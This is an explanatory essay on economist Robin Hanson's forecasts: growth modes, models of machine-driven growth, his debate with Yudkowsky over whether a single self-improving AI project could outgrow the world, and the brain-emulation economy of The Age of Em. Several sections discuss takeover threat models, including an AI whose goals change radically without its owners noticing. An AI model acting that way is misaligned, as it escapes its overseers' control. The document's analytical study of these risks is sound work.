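# Robin Hanson on brain emulations, AI takeoff and AI risk

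## Growth modes and the forecast of a machine economy

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who studies, among other things, how advanced artificial intelligence would change the economy. He expects machines that can do most human work to raise growth far above anything on record. He also expects the gains to arise across the whole economy, with no single project suddenly overpowering the rest. Before becoming an economist, he earned master's degrees in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to the university page *Robin D. Hanson*. His subjects in those years included artificial intelligence, according to BenBella Books' *Robin Hanson*. He later published much of his argument on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

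An *em*, or brain emulation, is software that copies the structure of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Hanson used the older word *upload* in his papers of the 1990s. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and a *foom* is a takeoff in which one small AI project improves itself so fast that it soon becomes more powerful than the rest of the world. Such growth would be *local*, meaning that it stays inside one project or firm. People who expect a foom usually also expect AI progress to be *lumpy*, coming from a few large innovations rather than many small ones. Hanson doubts both, and debated the point with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008. His side of the debate drew on a reading of economic history that he had worked out ten years earlier.

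### Three growth modes

In Hanson's account, world output has moved through a few *growth modes*, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. The time output takes to double, called the *doubling time*, dropped sharply from one mode to the next. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson tested the idea on 54 estimates of world output reaching back two million years. Most came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred ancient output from ancient population by assuming that people then lived close to subsistence. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with two newer population estimates.

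A sum of four exponential curves matched the series with an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbola, a curve on which growth accelerates all the time, had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. But one of the four exponentials, with a doubling time of 58 years, corresponded to no recognisable era and seemed to be there only to smooth the passage into industry. Hanson therefore tried three exponentials and joined them with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

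C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new modes. When a equals 1, the two add up. A large a gives an abrupt switch to whichever is bigger, and an a close to zero gives a very slow blend. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and a = 0.094 for industry, with an average error of 1.7%. Hanson interprets these values to mean that farmers competed with hunters for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other.

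Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that the next jump in the growth rate would resemble the earlier ones. He counted the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled every 34 million years, as the mode before hunting. The table applies each past speed-up to two starting points: 15 years, the doubling time of the world economy when he wrote, and 6.3 years, the doubling time that industry eventually reaches in the CES fit.

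| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Next doubling time, starting from 15 years | Next doubling time, starting from 6.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 36 days | 15 days |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 22 days | 9 days |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | 38 days | 16 days |

Hanson's best-known number, a world economy that doubles every week or two, comes from the last column. It depends heavily on the choice of curve. With the sum of four exponentials, Hanson got candidate doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, an eighty-fold spread. The CES version he preferred had a squared error only 8.5% smaller than that sum. His first announcement of the idea, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gave a range of one month to four years. In the abstract of his final version, Hanson gives a doubling time "measured in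 days, not years", but writes that the history only "weakly suggests" it.

The timing of the next transition is even less certain. Hunting lasted about nine doublings of output and farming about seven and a half, and industry had already passed nine when Hanson wrote, so the CES model put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. Counting doublings in a different way moved it to 2067 or 2075. Hanson also tested the models on data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials forecast a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold rise. His preferred CES model forecast only a 22-fold rise because it placed the arrival of industry forty years too late, though it got the industrial doubling time almost exactly right. He concluded that the models' growth rates are more reliable than their dates.

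### How machines could speed up growth

In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, an essay that Hal Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, Hanson looked for an input important enough to make an economy double in weeks. Land and energy take only a small part of spending, so cheaper energy or space colonies would not speed up growth that much. Human labour takes about 70% of world income, and its supply grows only as fast as the human population. Machines that could do nearly all human tasks would remove that limit.

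The formal version is the model that Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built from a standard growth equation:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Output Y depends on technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labour L is the sum of human workers H and machines U that are intelligent enough to replace them.

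While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers. Ordinary computers make the people who work alongside them more productive, and wages rise in step with output per person, as they usually have with machinery. But computer prices keep falling, and at some point a machine worker earns more than it costs. Investors then buy machine workers until the return on them equals the return on ordinary computers, which ties the wage to the price of a computer. Humans doing the same jobs get the same wage, so their pay falls as fast as computer prices do, possibly below what a human needs to live on.

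Growth changes at the same moment. Write g for the growth rate of output, g_A and g_H for the growth rates of technology and human population, and d for the rate at which computer prices fall. Before the switch,

g = (g_A + α·g_H + γ·d) / (1 − β − γ)

and after it the labour exponent α moves over to the computers:

g = (g_A + (α + γ)·d) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, and assumed that technology improves by 1% a year, population grows by 1.5% a year and computer prices halve every two years. The first equation then gives growth of 4.3% a year and a doubling time of 16 years. The second gives growth of 45% a year and a doubling time of 18 months. Growth is faster in the second equation because the weight on falling computer prices rises from 0.02 to 0.27, and the smaller denominator roughly doubles the effect of every term in the numerator.

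Hanson called these assumptions conservative, and some variations do make the result more extreme, while others make it less so. If technology improves with production experience, a fall in the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 is enough to cut the doubling time to 13 months. If customers insist on human service in some jobs, so that the human share falls only to 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months and wages rise again. The price trend matters just as much. If computer prices halved every four years, the second equation would give growth of about 25% and a doubling time of nearly three years. The model also assumes that investors can produce any kind of capital instantly and that capital never wears out, so it overstates the speed of the transition.

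Falling wages need not make people poor. If humans keep a constant share of capital, their income rises very fast along with output. But Hanson warned in the 2004 essay that people who own nothing but their labour could starve. The machines he had in mind there were brain emulations, because writing software to match human abilities might take centuries at the pace he had seen, while scanning and simulating a brain seemed likely to work within about fifty years. He had first sketched an economy of these emulations, or ems, in the 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First".

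Finney pointed to a tension in Hanson's work. Hanson (1998), in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, had argued that a single technology could push the world into fast growth only if it improved almost every kind of investment, and that any one technology was unlikely to do so quickly. Machine labour might be broad enough, since nearly every investment uses labour. That doesn't settle how fast firms could absorb it, and the growth model assumes they would have no difficulty.

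### Few transitions and poor ancient data

World output has gone through two transitions, to farming and to industry, and two cases are little evidence about a third. Hanson added one more by using animal brains, but he conceded that brain growth is not obviously growth in output. Holden Karnofsky, then of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *A note on historical economic growth* that there is no very strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern, but he still accepted Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess. A looser inference needs much less evidence. Garfinkel (2020) remarked in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that if growth has jumped twice, the odds of at least one more jump should be better than even. That seems about right, but it leaves the date and size of the jump open.

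The ancient data are a worse problem. Garfinkel traced one widely used set of population estimates, for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. De Long's series, and so Hanson's, relies on the same estimates for that period. Hanson had only two data points for the almost two million years before 10,000 BC, which is too few to test whether growth was exponential, since an exponential curve can fit any two points.

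In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson granted that the early data are "pretty poor" and tried to test the model against archaeology instead. If hunting was one long growth mode, growth should have picked up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without the revolution in human behaviour that many had supposed took place 50,000 years ago. As support, he cited stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden revolution, but they fit continuous acceleration, the main rival to his model, just as well.

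Two defenders of the rival view replied to Garfinkel's post. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that three exponentials have many more adjustable parameters than a hyperbola, yet fit the years after 1500 badly. David Roodman, who had built a hyperbolic model in Open Philanthropy's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, complained that Hanson's equations, taken literally, imply that the seeds of every later revolution were already present two million years ago and growing unseen. He also objected that the equations don't explain how one state of the economy leads to the next. But he admitted that the industrial revolution was unexpected under his own model, and that growth may well come in episodes.

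Hanson said that the causes of past transitions are mostly unknown, and he offered only a sketch of them. A new mode may need an economy of some minimum size or density, so that farming had to wait for enough hunters and industry for enough farmers. He tentatively suggested that a network of specialists sharing knowledge drove industrial growth, citing the number of scientific journals, which had doubled about every 15 years since 1750. The hyperbolic school has a better explanation. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes a loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and AI workers could restore it. The two camps disagree about the past, but Hanson's machine model also implies that such workers would speed up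 growth, since firms could build them as fast as they want.

### Christiano's doubling test

Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side, though one who still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In 2018, Christiano defined a slow takeoff in terms of economic growth, as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards, but it would give some years of warning.

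AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same four-to-one rule to the past. The rise of industry fits the rule, but the rise of farming does not. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having previously doubled in 4,000 years or less, and it probably broke the rule in the preceding period too. The data are the same doubtful estimates as before, but they contain a precedent for a fast takeoff.

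Hanson's own forecast is on the boundary between what Christiano calls slow and fast takeoff. His 2004 essay illustrates a transition as gradual as the industrial one, with world growth of 6% in 2040, barely more in 2041, then 8%, 14%, 50% and, in 2045, 150%. Output on that path grows by a factor of about 1.97 over the four years to the end of 2044, just short of the doubling that Christiano requires before the explosive year for a takeoff to count as slow. Hanson therefore expected a takeoff about as abrupt as the ones Christiano calls fast. His disagreement with the believers in foom was over their claim that it would be local, not over its speed.

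Output in late 2026 shows no sign of a new growth mode. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the government's revised estimate of November 25, which Axios (November 2026) reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. At that rate it would double in about 16 years, the same figure Hanson's model gives for a world without machine intelligence. He had also cited a median projection, with large uncertainty, of a one-to-two-year doubling time by around 2025, and that date has passed.

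Even the current industrial mode has grown more slowly than Hanson's model implies. His CES fit had industry overtaking farming in 2020, when his formula implies that world output doubles about every 12.5 years and is still speeding up. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found instead that growth over the past half-century lagged well behind the long-run trend. That is a reason to start the extrapolation from a doubling time of 15 years, which gives a next doubling time of three to five weeks.

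One quarter in one country is weak evidence about the world economy, and output may lag well behind what AI can do. A reply to the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case where AI substitutes perfectly for people and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI output grows from matching total human output to three times that amount. Four years before that year begins, AI adds only a little over 1% to output, less than an ordinary year's growth. In Hanson's illustration, growth also speeds up quickly, from a rise in 2041 that statisticians could mistake for noise to 500% a year in 2046.

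## Could one AI project outgrow the rest of the world?

An economy that doubles every few weeks could consist of thousands of firms growing together, as Hanson expects, or of one project that has far outgrown the others. Yudkowsky argued for the second possibility in a long exchange of posts on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again in 2011, when he and Hanson debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street. He thought a single AI could become far smarter than anything else within weeks or even hours, and could then quickly produce technology that humans would need decades to develop.

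Hanson objects that this story needs too many unlikely things to happen together. An AI that tries to improve itself must find a way to do so that is far faster than any earlier method. The method must work on a very wide range of tasks and keep yielding gains over many orders of magnitude, and the project must keep it secret throughout. The forum post *What are reasonable AI fears by Robin Hanson, 2023* quotes him as putting the probability at "much less than one percent". That figure is for a scenario in which the AI also becomes an agent, its goals change radically, and its owners fail to notice, though these further conditions concern harm more than growth.

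How small the number should be depends on whether the conditions tend to occur together. Suppose there are five, each with a one-in-three chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.4%. If the first makes each of the others 80% likely, it is about 14%. A reader commented under the same post that an AI able to improve itself would probably also advance in large jumps. So Hanson needs reasons to think that a self-improving project would still lack the other advantages.

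### Hanson's case from ordinary innovation

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). UberTool has tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improved versions to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

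The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team, which in the 1960s built the computer mouse, a working hypertext system and video conferencing as tools for making better tools. Engelbart understood what computers could do long before most people in the field, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of makers and users.

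Hanson makes a similar point about size in *AI Risk Again* (2023), arguing that the world economy grows steadily because nearly every innovation is tiny compared with it. He grants that the arrival of humans, farming and industry may each have come from a single underlying innovation. But those were the three biggest innovations in human history, and in each case large parts of the existing world grew together.

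Hanson thinks a small project would find it hard to build an AI with broad abilities, because "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many specialised parts. To out-innovate the world, a project would need better versions of thousands of these parts. He has compared the lone AI project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and expects to build it in his own shop.

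Secrecy also puts a project at a disadvantage, because a project that sells nothing earns no revenue from its discoveries, while its rivals can trade and build on one another's work. In 2008 Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leaks, shared standards and competitors' need for inputs from one another all narrow the gap. He thinks farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

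Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist, agreed with Hanson on Econlib (2013) that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places. Caplan was surprised only that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

A related dispute concerns how many tasks a single system will perform. Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI would consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms, with separate services for learning a task and doing it. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that systems trained end to end usually beat systems assembled from parts, so a single general agent would eventually outperform the services. Hanson discussed Drexler's proposal in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) and distinguished lumpy tasks from lumpy innovation.

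Hanson answered by applying the economics of firm size to AI projects. Firms make things themselves when the work needs tight coordination or is hard to specify in a contract, and otherwise they do better to buy them. Marx expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies, but most scholars now think he overestimated the advantages of size. The comparison between firms and AI projects is weaker than it looks, because a firm pays for every extra department, whereas a model that has learned one task from text may learn the next with almost no extra training.

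### Self-improvement and its returns

Yudkowsky's main evidence was the human brain. Evolution had been improving animals for hundreds of millions of years, and then one species overtook all the others very quickly by evolutionary standards. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. If he is right, a limited change in design can greatly improve ability at nearly all tasks.

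Hanson sees the same episode as a one-time gain that let people pass on what they had learned. In his view, their power came from the knowledge that accumulated afterwards. At Jane Street he said that a group of people with better-designed brains, left alone in a forest, would still lose to ordinary people supported by a civilisation.

Yudkowsky's second step is to argue that neither evolution nor culture improves the designer. Evolution remained the same blind process however clever its products became, and people can write books and build computers but can't redesign their own brains. But an AI that rewrites itself gets better at doing so. He thought this kind of compounding explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

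Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the argument as a question about returns on investment: when a mind spends its abilities on improving itself, how much further improvement does it get back? Suppose that each unit of improvement makes possible k further units. With k = 0.8, a first gain of one unit leads to

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

and the process dies out at five units. With k = 1.1, the total reaches about 16 units after ten rounds and about 1,160 after fifty, and it has no limit as long as k stays above 1. How fast this looks from outside depends on the length of a round, which might be an hour or a year. In practice k would also change along the way, since the easiest improvements tend to come first.

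Yudkowsky looked for evidence about returns in the growth of hominid brains. Brains kept getting bigger as hominids evolved, and he took this to suggest that each addition was worth more than the last, presumably because the wiring had improved. The inference is indirect because it concerns the survival value of brain tissue, and a bigger brain might have helped a hominid survive by winning contests with other hominids. Yudkowsky presented the subject as an open problem and proposed that each side write down its return curves so that historical evidence could refute them.

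Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought built such a model in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They assume that AI has taken over AI research and that the supply of chips stays fixed, so all progress comes from software. Their key parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles.

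Progress speeds up if r is above 1. Each doubling of software doubles the effective number of AI researchers, while the total effort needed for the next doubling rises by a factor of 2^(1/r). At r = 1.2, their central value, each doubling therefore takes 11% less time than the one before, while at r = 0.8 it takes 19% more. They consider anything from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible, so progress could either fizzle out or accelerate explosively. They give about a 60% chance that such a process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

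Neither k nor r measures who gets the gains. Take a project with 1% of the world's capacity for AI research, and let k be 1.1 for everyone. If improvements spread freely, everybody's capacity grows at the same rate and the project still has 1%, however fast the growth. To match all the others combined, it needs between six and seven more doublings than they do, so it must keep its gains to itself or get a better k than its rivals.

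Faster growth makes a head start more valuable. A six-month lead puts a project ahead by a factor of two when abilities double every six months, and by a factor of 64 when they double every month. Hanson's view therefore requires rivals to catch up sooner as growth speeds up. A software explosion is the hardest case for his view, because a lab could improve its programs without waiting for chip makers and power companies to grow.

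### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the Google-owned lab DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without human games or hand-built features. It used one neural network where earlier versions had used two. After three days of self-play it was better than any human, and it ran on four of Google's specialised chips.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side. Hanson had treated accumulated knowledge as the main barrier to rapid gains, but the program did better without the knowledge of Go that players had built up over centuries. DeepMind had also managed without a market of firms supplying specialised components. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far beyond human ability, without self-improvement. Yudkowsky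 granted that Go is a closed system suited to self-play, and that the program was not a general AI.

Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple tools that are superhuman at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Systems that do many things have always needed complicated combinations of such tools, and most of the work goes into managing the complexity. In *How Different AGI Software*, he accepted that a small team working in secret can sometimes make a big advance in one product, but he thinks most value comes from many small advances made during detailed practice.

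Hanson argued in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that a single large gain should not much change anyone's estimate of how often large gains happen, just as one big earthquake does not change the known distribution of earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also said that the complexity of strong, broad AI systems, once they existed, would bear on the main question. That was a fair test, and systems it could be applied to appeared within a few years.

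### How often technology jumps

Hanson's earthquake comparison assumes that someone knows the distribution. The best attempt to measure it is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group extended until 2020. AI Impacts collected historical data on 38 trends, such as bridge spans and the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled.

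| Type of event | Number of events |
|---|---|
| More than 100 years of progress, clearly off the earlier trend | 10 |
| Between 10 and 100 years, clearly off the earlier trend | 5 |
| At least 10 years, but against a trend too unclear to judge | 48 |

Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one jump of the largest and clearest kind. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's progress. These figures are more like upper limits than typical rates, because AI Impacts mostly picked trends that looked likely to contain a jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a broader list of 50 technologies and estimated that about four would show one, which may still be too many.

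*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how several of the ten events did little for the people behind them. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a long letter would still have arrived sooner by ship, and the cable failed after about a month. A foom would need a jump in nearly every ability at once, and none of the ten events comes close to that.

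Nuclear weapons fit Yudkowsky's argument best. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half to twice the strength of TNT, weight for weight. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. They depended on a chain reaction that starts only above a critical mass, and a self-improving AI whose k passes 1 would cross a similar threshold.

The survey found no such jump in AI. The ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress. Nor was there a jump of that size with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the boom in deep learning, but this finding is weak because AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

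### After large language models

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* is the most complete scoring of the old debate. It uses evidence up to 2023 and puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. The table lists its clearest verdicts.

| Question | Hanson expected | Yudkowsky expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-coded database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Language models made no use of it |
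| Can AI systems share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | Only with great difficulty | Developers routinely reuse trained networks, and can even merge some by averaging them |
| Do improvements in one project help others? | Yes | Mostly no | A better version of the standard network design helps with text, speech and images alike |
| Does AI need a lot of computing power? | Yes | No; a desktop from 1996 might be enough | Computing power for large training runs doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020 |

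Three of these four favor Hanson, and the ones about sharing matter most for locality. Yudkowsky had argued that each AI would encode its knowledge in its own way, so gains would stay where they arose. Hanson predicted the opposite, reasoning that early designs of a technology usually vary widely and then converge.

The evidence on generality favours Yudkowsky. A fairly simple network, trained to predict text, learned to translate, write programs and answer questions in medicine and law without a separate module for each. This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's picture of thousands of specialised parts, and it is the test Hanson proposed in 2017. But Yudkowsky was not entirely right. He has admitted that deep learning generalised "much faster and earlier" than he had argued to Hanson. He counts this error in his own favour because the outcome was even further from Hanson's position than his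 own prediction was.

But the same surprise weakens the case for foom. Yudkowsky had expected rapid gains to come from an AI rewriting itself, but they came from larger training runs that people designed and paid for. He now finds it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence before a foom begins.

It is harder to judge who was right about accumulated content. AlphaGo Zero did without human knowledge, but language models are first trained on a large part of everything people have written, which is roughly what Hanson said a capable AI would need. He didn't foresee how easily one system could take it all in. The number of insights is also disputed. Yudkowsky had guessed that about ten insights separated AI from human ability, and perhaps only one or two. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements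 on GPT-3, which fits Hanson's view. But the first system to reach a new level often contains improvised fixes that later systems drop.

Scott Alexander leans the other way from the 2023 retrospective. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he writes that Hanson's position has probably become less relevant, because machine learning has advanced so much faster than the brain emulation Hanson expected to come first. That is a fair criticism of Hanson's forecast of how AI would arrive, but it is weaker against his doubts about locality, which rest on how innovations spread.

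Those doubts have held up so far. In *Foom Update* (2022), Hanson noted that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best, which he called weak evidence against one system pulling far ahead. The leaders are still close in late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the front, and the best openly available models, which come from China, are some months behind. The leaders are large companies with many suppliers and customers, not the small team in a basement that Yudkowsky had in mind. They resemble the AI suppliers Hanson described in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023).

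However, the leading labs also have stronger models they have not released, so comparing public models understates their lead. A lag of some months will also matter more if progress speeds up.

Hanson said that a second big lump would count for more than AlphaGo Zero alone. A sudden jump in language models would be such a lump, and text prediction, unlike Go, underlies a very broad range of abilities. To call the jump local, we would also need to know that rival labs had not made it at about the same time.

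Hanson also wrote in *Foom Update* that the new systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". A year later, in *AI Risk Again*, he added that a language model could not even attempt a foom unless it was very good at designing and testing alternative AI architectures. The first observation is out of date, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research.

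That makes self-improvement much more plausible than it was in 2022, but it doesn't give a value for k. Human research and additional chips also contribute to newer models' gains. Estimating k would require knowing how much of each model's improvement came from the previous model's work, and whether that contribution was growing. Locality would still depend on how soon other labs had equally good research models.

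## The brain-emulation economy of The Age of Em

A programmer can move software to a new kind of computer without knowing how the software works, as long as she understands its programming language. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) proposed treating the human brain the same way. Engineers would learn how each small unit of the brain, such as a cell or a synapse, responds to signals, then copy a whole brain unit by unit, still without a theory of how it thinks. Hanson (2016) expanded the essay into *The Age of Em*, a book about the society such copies would form.

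### Assumptions and method

In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk he gave while working out the scenario, Hanson (2012) says emulation needs three technologies: cheap, fast, parallel computers; scanners that record a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail; and a good enough model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.

The book also assumes that emulation arrives before anyone builds human-level AI in another way, and that for a while people can copy ems but make only small changes to them, comparable to the effects of psychiatric drugs. Nobody can merge two ems that have grown apart, or extract the part of one that is good at music.

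This last restriction lets Hanson say a lot about ems, because economists know much more about people than about arbitrary minds, and an em remembers being a person. He applies standard findings about wages, firms and cities to a world with one new technology. He assumes light regulation and strong competition, the conditions under which he thinks economic predictions are most reliable, and he describes the period after the first shocks have passed. He leaves aside whether ems are conscious.

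*The Age of Em* describes one scenario in great detail, down to the swear words ems might use. Hanson put the chance of that exact future at far below one in a thousand, but he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the futures that meet his assumptions. Reviewers quote the book's figure for all futures as 10%, while Hanson gives it as 5% in a later post.

Hanson cited John Watkins, an engineer who in 1900 predicted life a century later, as evidence that such forecasts can succeed. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, checked Watkins's 28 predictions and found only eight that were even somewhat correct.

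### How copying lowers wages

Invented numbers can illustrate the wage argument. Suppose an em who works as a contract lawyer, the trade Hanson chose in 1994, costs $3 an hour to run, and clients pay $30 for an hour of her work. A lender can pay for a copy, which can start at once without training, and take a share of the $27 surplus. Other lenders do the same, and the extra lawyers push the price down to $20 and then to $10. Copying remains profitable until pay falls close to the cost of running an em, including the hours she rests. If she runs for three hours for every two she works, that cost is $4.50 per working hour.

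The lawyer also has to agree to the copying. Suppose Anna thinks a copy's life would be worth living only if it earned $12 an hour, while Beth would be content with $5. Anna stops making copies when the wage falls to $12, but Beth continues until it reaches $5. Soon nearly all contract lawyers are copies of Beth, and Anna has left the trade, as has any human lawyer who needs $15 an hour for food and rent. Total pay can still rise, from $30,000 an hour for 1,000 lawyers earning $30 each to $100,000 for 20,000 copies of Beth earning $5 each.

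A few people like Beth are enough, provided they don't conspire to keep wages up and no government stops them from copying themselves. Hanson thought a ban in one country would only move the transition to another. The supply of hardware must also be easy to expand. If factories can't keep up, the copies bid up the price of computers, and the $3 rises to the level of the wage. Workers still end up with little, but the surplus goes to whoever owns the computers.

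This process would also change what the typical worker values. In 1994 Hanson expected lenders to seek out capable people who value life "even when life is hard or short", since they are most likely to repay. Human evolution is slow compared with economic change, but ems could go through many generations of copies while the economy changed only a little. He did not expect ems to become as poor as possible, because selection would favour the lines of copies with the highest long-run return on investment, and these would keep any leisure that improved their work enough to raise that return.

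### Clans, speeds and cities

Firms would copy only the most productive workers, so most of the trillions of ems could be copies of a few hundred humans. Copies of the same person would form a clan. An em who met a stranger might already know his character well from other members of his clan. Firms might copy whole teams so that friends and lovers would stay together.

Many copies would exist only for a short task. In Hanson's example, a plumber splits into a thousand copies each morning. Each does two hours of plumbing, then all but one of them end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. He remembers an easy life, but he and his copies spend about 99% of their hours working. Hanson thinks many ems would see ending this way as no worse than forgetting a party, and that those who could not accept it would leave few copies.

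Ems could also run at different speeds. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, up to perhaps ten million times human speed. One fast manager could then do the work of 21 ordinary ones, without the meetings they would need to reach agreement. Ems could also retire cheaply by slowing down, because running at a thousandth of the usual speed would cost a thousandth as much.

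Speed limits how far apart ems can be. Ems who meet in virtual reality don't need to travel, but their signals can't go faster than light, and a fast em notices the delay sooner. Hanson's figures fit a simple rule:

greatest comfortable distance ≈ 16,000 km / speed-up

Two people can meet across the Earth at human speed. The maximum distance falls to 1,000 km at 16 times human speed, about 60 km at 256 times, and one metre at 16 million times. Fast ems would therefore crowd into the centres of a few very dense cities, with slower ones around them. Traffic congestion, which limits the size of human cities, would hardly matter.

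The Age of Em describes an economy that doubles every month because factories could produce workers as well as machines. Hanson based this rate partly on past growth modes and partly on manufacturing speeds. Some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks.

Humans would live on their capital, as in Hanson's growth model. If $1,000 in shares doubled every month along with the economy, it would be worth about $4 million after a year. Hanson compares these owners to today's retirees. People don't rob and kill retirees, partly because doing so would threaten the laws and institutions everyone else relies on.

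### Today's wealth as a brief exception

Hanson thinks the wealth of the past few centuries is an exception to the norm of living near subsistence. In his 2009 Overcoming Bias essay *This is the Dream Time*, he calculates that if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years. The galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms, so income growth must slow. Meanwhile, some groups, such as the Hutterites, have large families even in rich countries, and they will make up a growing share of each generation. Unless a strong central power limits births, population will catch up with output.

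The title comes from the Aboriginal Australian term for a sacred time that establishes a society's values and laws. In Hanson's dreamtime, people are rich enough to survive acting on false beliefs, and selection has not yet removed habits that leave them with fewer descendants. His main example is rich people having far fewer children than they could support. He expects our poorer descendants to see the world more clearly and to be basically happy.

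The arithmetic shows that growth must end, but poverty would return only if the wish for a large family passed reliably from parents to children for a very long time and nobody limited births. One commenter on the essay objected that societies would restrict reproduction wherever it caused trouble. Ems make Hanson's case stronger, because a copy inherits all of the original's values and can immediately make more copies. But copying depends on hardware, which a government could control more easily than births.

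Near the essay's fifteenth anniversary, Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that he had not thought much about how hard and painful a return to stronger selection might be.

### What selection would leave of a person

Alexander liked the book and accepted most of its account of what cheap ems would do, but he worried that the process would go further than Hanson describes. If employers can adjust ems' brains at all, they can give them permanent doses of stimulants, suppress their sexuality, and control the parts of the brain that produce pleasure. He expected ems to be "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman".

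He saw that path ending in what he called an Ascended Economy, an idea he drew from the philosopher Nick Land. In such an economy, output grows but benefits no one. Algorithms lend money to automated companies, which make batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies.

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander undervalued both work and the human mind. Alexander has a demanding full-time job and also writes long essays, and Hanson doubted that drugs to stop Alexander's mind from wandering would make him more productive. He argued that rest breaks raise output even among motivated workers, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that friendships and office politics help people get things done. In his view, the mind's features helped our ancestors compete, so employers would do better to adapt them than to remove them.

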